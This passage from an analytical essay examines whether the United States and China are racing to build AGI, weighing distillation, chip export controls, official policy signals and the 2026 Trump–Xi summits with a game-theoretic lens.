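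It is much less clear how much distillation helped. The agencies called it the "core" of the six companies' strategy. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude, measured its role in China's AI sector as a whole. A few billion tokens is a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a model can learn far more per token from a stronger model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages.

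How much of Chinese companies' progress depends on copying affects what a given lag implies about the future. According to Epoch, the frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a lag of seven months is about 8 points. If Chinese companies achieve 14 points a year by themselves, the lag would stay at seven months even if American companies cut off all access. If they could manage only 7 points a year alone and owe the rest to copying, then a year after the cutoff they would be about 15 points, or 13 months, behind. The lag before the cutoff is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one is true.

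Whether China depends on copying matters a great deal to a government considering restraint. If it does, an American pause would slow China too, since there would be nothing new to copy, and Andreessen's warning that a pause would let China close the gap is somewhat weaker. China could still catch up with the paused models, but it would need to do its own work to pass them. If China's progress is independent, it could pass a paused American laboratory within months. If China does copy, spending more to move faster would mostly give the United States a short lead.

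Some indirect evidence comes from K3's poor results on hacking tests, which a headline in The Decoder suggests distillation may explain. That would make sense if American companies refuse to answer the most dangerous questions, because a copier could not collect those answers. But Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking. A better test would be to see how the lag changes after American companies block a route or withhold a model for several months.

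### The case that China is not racing to AGI

*Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race had begun. In October 2026 they and Matthew Rendall argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China still did not seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that neither country has the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes in his 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated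 actors." They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the outcome. That interest is a good reason to distrust the lobbyists, but it doesn't show that their claim is false, so the stronger evidence has to come from China itself.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, presents that evidence as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer cites a 2023 meeting at which the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Skeptic replies that a couple of months later the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained it as general-purpose AI, in contrast to AI built for a single task. The industry ministry then listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots in a funding round for projects that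 included data centers with only 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The Skeptic also points to AI Plus, a policy of putting AI to use throughout the economy, and jokes that it means AI plus anything except AGI. Xi kept this emphasis on applications at a Politburo study session on April 25, 2025, when he called for AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and warned of unprecedented risks. The AI Plus plan that the government issued that August aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The party's October 2025 proposals for the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, also call for China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI. China could meet all of these goals without building the world's most capable model.

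Chinese regulation also does not fit the picture of a government racing to develop AI. Such a government would be expected to exempt its best companies from the licensing process that delayed Ernie Bot by five months. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, adds that China's national AI safety standards explicitly cover the loss of control over AI. Such standards can be weak in practice, though, and content rules do not necessarily slow laboratory research.

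### The case that it is racing

The leading Chinese laboratories say openly that they aim to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek has said so, and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it the company's ultimate goal. He reasons that wages make up half the world's output, so a technology that replaced most human work would create the world's largest industry. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted the AGI-Next summit, where Yang spoke alongside AI leaders from Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

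The state has also committed large sums. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years in January 2025, at an event that every major economic ministry attended. The third round of the national chip fund was worth $47 billion. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition."

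The Skeptic can answer most of this. The bank's money comes to $28 billion a year for robots, new materials and biotechnology as well as AI models, and cautious state banks will choose where it goes. Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years is $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon alone spent in 2024. China would also want its own chips for its factories and army even if it weren't aiming for AGI.

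The Believer and the Skeptic disagree about why China had no clusters of 100,000 chips. The Believer blames the export controls and says that China would build such clusters if it could. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across small data centers that often stood partly idle. If the Skeptic's numbers are right, a chip shortage cannot be the whole explanation. But many of those chips were weaker than Nvidia's best, and chips already installed in different cities are hard to combine.

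ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, partly because there was no sign of a "whole-nation" effort to concentrate resources. About three weeks later, at the April study session, Xi said that China should use the strengths of its "new whole-nation system", meaning state-led mobilization for a priority technology, to develop AI. This somewhat weakened the Skeptic's position. But Xi used the phrase in the same passage as the call for practical applications, and it is much weaker evidence of a whole-nation effort than a merged national laboratory would be.

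Chinese military researchers have also trained defense systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Any large army would adopt AI that already exists, so the finding is weak evidence of whether Beijing expects AGI or is hurrying toward it.

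On balance, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government helps them but hasn't made AGI the national goal. ChinaTalk objected that the question treats China as a single actor. An American official might reply that the difference between the companies and the government is unimportant, because Beijing could take over a laboratory that succeeded. That possibility is a good reason to watch the laboratories closely, but it isn't evidence that the government is pushing them to move faster.

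### Whether the United States is racing

American leaders say much more plainly that they are in a race. The administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." In the Brookings discussion, Ryan Hass said the administration often uses this language to explain its push for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. Removing rules that might slow a country's own developers is the first half of the test for racing.

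The other half is slowing the competitor. The export controls fit that aim, but the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China doesn't. Rendall and his co-authors take such sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Officials might answer that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That could be a sensible way to compete for markets, but it would be an odd choice for a government that expected AGI within a few years and thought that coming first would decide everything.

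Competition among American companies explains much of the speed of US AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want the same customers, investors and researchers, and they would probably hurry even if China had no AI industry. Congress has not funded a national AGI project, and private investors supply most of the money. The companies can still use China as an argument against regulation.

So neither government clearly passes the test, though the US government comes closer in what it says and how it treats its own developers.

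### Evidence that would separate the two views

Much of the usual evidence cannot settle the argument about China. A government racing to AGI would subsidize chips and praise its best laboratories, and so would one that wanted self-sufficiency and growth. The two would be more likely to differ in these ways:

| | Racing to AGI | Self-sufficiency and wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | Beijing gathers them in a few huge data centers | Cities and companies keep their own |
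| American chips on offer | Companies buy all they can | Beijing limits purchases to help Chinese chipmakers |
| Licensing | Leading laboratories get exemptions | Every public chatbot goes through review |
| Research | The state imposes secrecy | Companies go on publishing |

ChinaTalk said that the first of these, together with a change in official tone, would change its mind. The evidence on American chips is also valuable because refusing them means giving up the best hardware for the sake of domestic suppliers. A government would be unlikely to do that if it thought a few months might decide the contest.

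The open release of Chinese models is harder to interpret. In July 2026 Xi publicly committed China to open-source AI, and the ChinaTalk hosts wondered whether the promise would last. For now China gives up little by keeping it, because a country that is behind has few secrets that the leading country needs, and free models attract users abroad. If a Chinese company took the lead and still gave away its best model, that would be much harder to reconcile with the view that China is racing.

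## Whether responses to one shock helped to cause the next

Neither government clearly fits the definition of racing, but each could still be pushing the other toward it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that the story of a race with China could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of American controls and Chinese escalation. For the years since 2022, the claim amounts to a chain of four steps:

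- The export controls pushed Chinese companies toward efficient models and domestic chips.
- The success of one of those companies, DeepSeek, alarmed Washington.
- The alarm led Washington to act in ways it otherwise would not have.
- Beijing took those actions as proof of hostility and changed its own behavior.

Even if all four steps happened, the reactions might have died out. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled arms races by treating each side's effort as a response to the other's. Suppose China answers each unit of new American effort with 0.6 units of its own, and the United States answers each Chinese unit with 0.5. One American unit then produces 0.6 Chinese units, which produce 0.3 more American units, and so on. American effort eventually totals 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 units. Effort would grow without limit only if the two response rates multiplied to at least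 1, so one shock can help cause the next without causing endless escalation.

### From the export controls to DeepSeek

The controls directly influenced some of DeepSeek's engineering. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. In its report on V3, the company describes setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips. A company with unrestricted H100s would have had less need to do this, although models of V3's design send a lot of data between chips on any hardware.

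Other savings had less to do with US export controls. V3 uses only a small part of the model for each token and does much of its arithmetic at low precision, which would cut costs in any country. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips. Liang Wenfeng said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but most of its Chinese competitors would have had to economize even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any of its chips.

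*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and that companies adapted with permitted chips, efficient models and better software. They have been much less successful at replacing Nvidia. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that wants to preserve the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

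Without any controls, DeepSeek would have had more and better chips, and might have matched OpenAI sooner. The controls therefore may not have been necessary for a Chinese success. But they probably made it more of a shock, because Americans who trusted the controls expected less from China.

### Washington's actions after DeepSeek

The alarm in Washington described in the previous sections was real, but it is harder to say whether it changed policy. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before Nvidia's fall. David Sacks then used R1 to defend the decision, saying it showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO," as Transformer recounts.

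The AI Action Plan has a similar history. On January 23, 2025, four days before Nvidia's fall, Trump ordered his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI within 180 days. The White House published it on July 23 as *Winning the Race*. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers, more government purchases of AI and more exports of American technology. Companies and officials had wanted most of this before they heard of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success may have influenced two smaller proposals more, one to encourage American open-weight models and the other to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

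Decisions about chips are a better test because the US government changed course twice. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 revision banned the H800. The H20 does less than half as much computing as the revised limit allowed, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. On April 15, 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell the H20 in China because the US government feared the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

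DeepSeek made this restriction more urgent, and officials were discussing it within days of Nvidia's fall. But the idea dated from the Biden administration, and the evidence for it predated R1. *Whack-a-Chip* (November 2024) reported that Chinese laboratories were training leading models on permitted chips, including the H20. The paper concluded that better software could overcome limits on hardware, but officials decided to tighten the limits.

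The H20 restriction lasted three months. On July 14, 2025, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as a bargaining tool in trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. On December 8, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20.

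A different idea of the race can explain these sales more easily than alarm over DeepSeek, which should have led to tighter controls. Sacks argued that America wins if the world runs on its technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction." If AGI is not close, there is a stronger case for selling chips to China.

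The Commerce Department tightened chip controls again after Kimi K3, restricting foreign companies' remote access to advanced American chips on November 16, 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers must now identify the end users they serve in countries such as China. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries. In July, Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand, so K3 may have helped to bring the rule about. But the House had already passed a bill on remote access, which was introduced in 2025. The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before the rule was a more immediate reason to act. He resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected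 of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### What Beijing did in return

In early 2025, soon after R1's success, Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The authorities reportedly worried that the travelers might reveal secrets or that Washington might have them detained. In 2018, Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. The instruction came before the H20 restriction and the Action Plan, so neither could have caused it. More likely, R1's success convinced Beijing that these people were worth protecting from a danger it had perceived for years.

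China's discouragement of Nvidia purchases looks more like a reaction. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, an idea the Action Plan had also endorsed. The Financial Times reported in August that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted Chinese leaders and led regulators to discourage purchases of the H20. In September, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for China. More than a year later, Bessent said there was still a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

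Even without an insult, Beijing had the most reason to discourage purchases when Washington allowed them, because cheap access to a better foreign chip threatens any government's effort to build its own chip industry. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to "double down" on a self-reliant supply chain. Washington had strengthened that incentive by stopping sales in April and resuming them in July, which showed that it could interrupt supply.

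| Step | Reason officials gave | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI leaders told to avoid US travel, early 2025 | Risk of detention and leaks | None known, but the fear dated from 2018 |
| US restricts the H20, April 2025 | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer | Discussed under Biden |
| US allows H20 sales again, July 2025 | Trade talks and Chinese dependence on American chips | No, a reversal |
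| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Race for global dominance | Ordered before Nvidia's fall |
| China discourages Nvidia purchases, from July 2025 | Security risks and tracking | Self-sufficiency was an old goal |
| US allows H200 sales, December 2025 | Revenue and Chinese dependence | No, a further loosening |
| US restricts remote access, November 2026 | Evasion through other countries | House bill from 2025 |

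Officials in both countries cited the other to justify nearly every step, including steps in opposite directions, so their citations are weak evidence of what caused those steps. The dates are more useful, and they suggest that DeepSeek and K3 sped up decisions that had already been proposed.

Public language may itself have done harm. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is only one person's account, but it suggests a plausible way for the prophecy to fulfill itself, in which cautious officials lose arguments at home even if China's leaders do not change their minds about the United States.

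### Reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with the rival

Commercial competition could have produced much of the same speed. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. That is about 37 times the average yearly spending in Alibaba's investment plan. Alibaba is only one Chinese company, and the American total includes data centers for other purposes. Even so, companies that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China could have spent far less.

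National policies also predate the five shocks. American companies soon cited China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI in their arguments in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal panel chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The October 2022 rule thus followed earlier alarm about China, which suggests the chain began at least five years before DeepSeek's success.

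Some companies gain from talk of an AI race with China whether or not it is true. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how technology companies have used the race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. According to Transformer's article, which draws on this paper, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI." The day after Trump's inauguration, and before the DeepSeek panic, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president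 that America must win the "AI war."

Companies also used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies would stay ahead, while Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology. Invoking the race therefore doesn't by itself determine what Washington does. In Richardson's terms, lobbying probably raises the American response rate, because companies have proposals ready when a shock occurs. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people making these arguments believe them, and discloses that its main funder has supported CSET and RAND, two of the research organizations that shaped Biden's policy.

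Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for one such argument, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The argument assumes that the extra speed would produce a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that the lead would improve security by more than the lost safeguards would have. Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

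Those percentages are a poor measure of a lead, for the reasons given in the previous section. American companies have also stayed several months ahead, on average, because they replaced their best models before Chinese companies could overtake them. A supporter of deregulation could say that they must therefore keep moving fast. Abiri's argument is stronger against giving up a permanent safeguard for a single burst of speed.

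Invoking competition with China does not always work, either. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. In July, only months after DeepSeek's success, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which many states disliked.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first in Beijing. Just before the Beijing meeting, the White House accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" copying of American AI and the State Department sanctioned three Chinese satellite imagery companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai nevertheless said the meeting had helped make discussions of AI more pragmatic and called the long-term prospects for cooperation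 promising.

Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25 produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, whose next exchange is due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

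The two governments described the talks differently. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's list uses "AI." *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments." Neither government promised to slow anything down. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump intended to leave AI regulation as it was.

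Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. But he also described a narrower rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions." A defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

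The Shenzhen understanding would also be difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether an officer has considered a computer's recommendation or merely clicked to approve it. Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of decisions, so it would be even harder to verify.

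Such a promise can still be useful. In Charness's experiments, messages helped players cooperate when both wanted the same outcome. Neither government wants a machine to start a war by accident, so each has its own reason to keep this promise. That also makes the promise weak evidence about whether either will race to build AGI, since a government could put an officer in charge of every weapon and still hurry to build it.

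American actions that week were less reassuring. The Commerce Department released the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who announced the agreement with Xi, runs the Treasury. He said that competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

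### How a call to slow down sounded in China

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development for the sake of safety. Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Taken at face value, these statements might have been welcome to a Chinese official worried about an American race.

A Global Times article, which the Russian state news agency Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies wanted to stop competitors from catching up: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the risk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, thought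 Americans feared that other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat others.

Amodei had made this interpretation easy by also urging Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation, which would hurt Chinese laboratories whether or not American ones slowed down. He could reply that a slowdown is safe only if China cannot use it to overtake the United States, and he called the possibility that China would not slow down too the "toughest dilemma." But a proposal under which American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones lose access to chips is hard to distinguish from an attempt to protect the American lead.

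Amodei also could not speak for the government. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not pause AI development without losing its edge to China, and Bessent said that the country had to stay ahead. If Chinese leaders thought such a debate had a 60 percent chance of occurring in a restrained United States and a 50 percent chance in a hostile one, seeing it would raise a 20 percent estimate of US restraint to only 23 percent.

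The Global Times chose experts who agreed with its argument, and their views may not be the leadership's. Xi's government agreed to the AI Dialogue within days of the article. But the suspicion had also appeared elsewhere. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators had described the American request for AI talks in July as a sign that Washington feared losing its advantage.

Some Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese talk about safety. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives criticized him. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centers.

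### Whether behavior followed the signals

In the assurance game, each step a government takes should raise or lower its rival's estimate of that government's restraint. The rival should then cooperate more if the estimate rises and less if it falls.

| Step | Effect it should have | What the other side did next |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese travel limits | Lowers the American estimate slightly | Restricted the H20, then allowed it again |
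| H20 restriction | Lowers the Chinese estimate | Xi called again for self-reliance |
| US AI Action Plan | Lowers the Chinese estimate | Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body three days later |
| Discouraging Nvidia purchases | Raises the American estimate | Allowed H200 sales, then restricted remote access |
| H200 permission | Raises the Chinese estimate | Companies placed few orders |
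| Remote-access rule | Lowers the Chinese estimate | Xi reached the understanding on military AI three days later |

The pattern is weak because only the H20 restriction clearly preceded the expected response, and Xi had already been calling for self-reliance for years. Li's proposal was probably ready before the Action Plan came out, since he made it at an annual conference. Trade also mattered more than it does in the game. The two governments were negotiating tariffs throughout, and both had reasons to hold summits whatever they thought of each other's AI plans.

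China's reluctance to buy Nvidia chips should have been reassuring, since it is evidence against a race to AGI. Bessent instead described it as an effort by China to build its own chips, and said China was probably many years behind. He may be right, but he treated the refusal as information about how fast China is progressing and ignored what it suggests about China's intent.

The H200 decision shows how a real concession can fail to change behavior. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 20 percent and thought a restrained government three times as likely as a racing one to allow the sales. Their estimate should have risen to 43 percent, still well below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example. If they believed Lutnick and Sacks, who had presented chip sales as a way to keep China dependent, they might have thought a restrained government only one and a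 half times as likely to allow the sales, which would have raised the estimate to 27 percent.

A second concession as convincing as the first could have raised the estimate from 43 to 69 percent, just above the threshold. The remote-access rule was a step in the other direction. If it signaled racing as strongly as the H200 sales signaled restraint, it would have lowered the estimate back to 20 percent.
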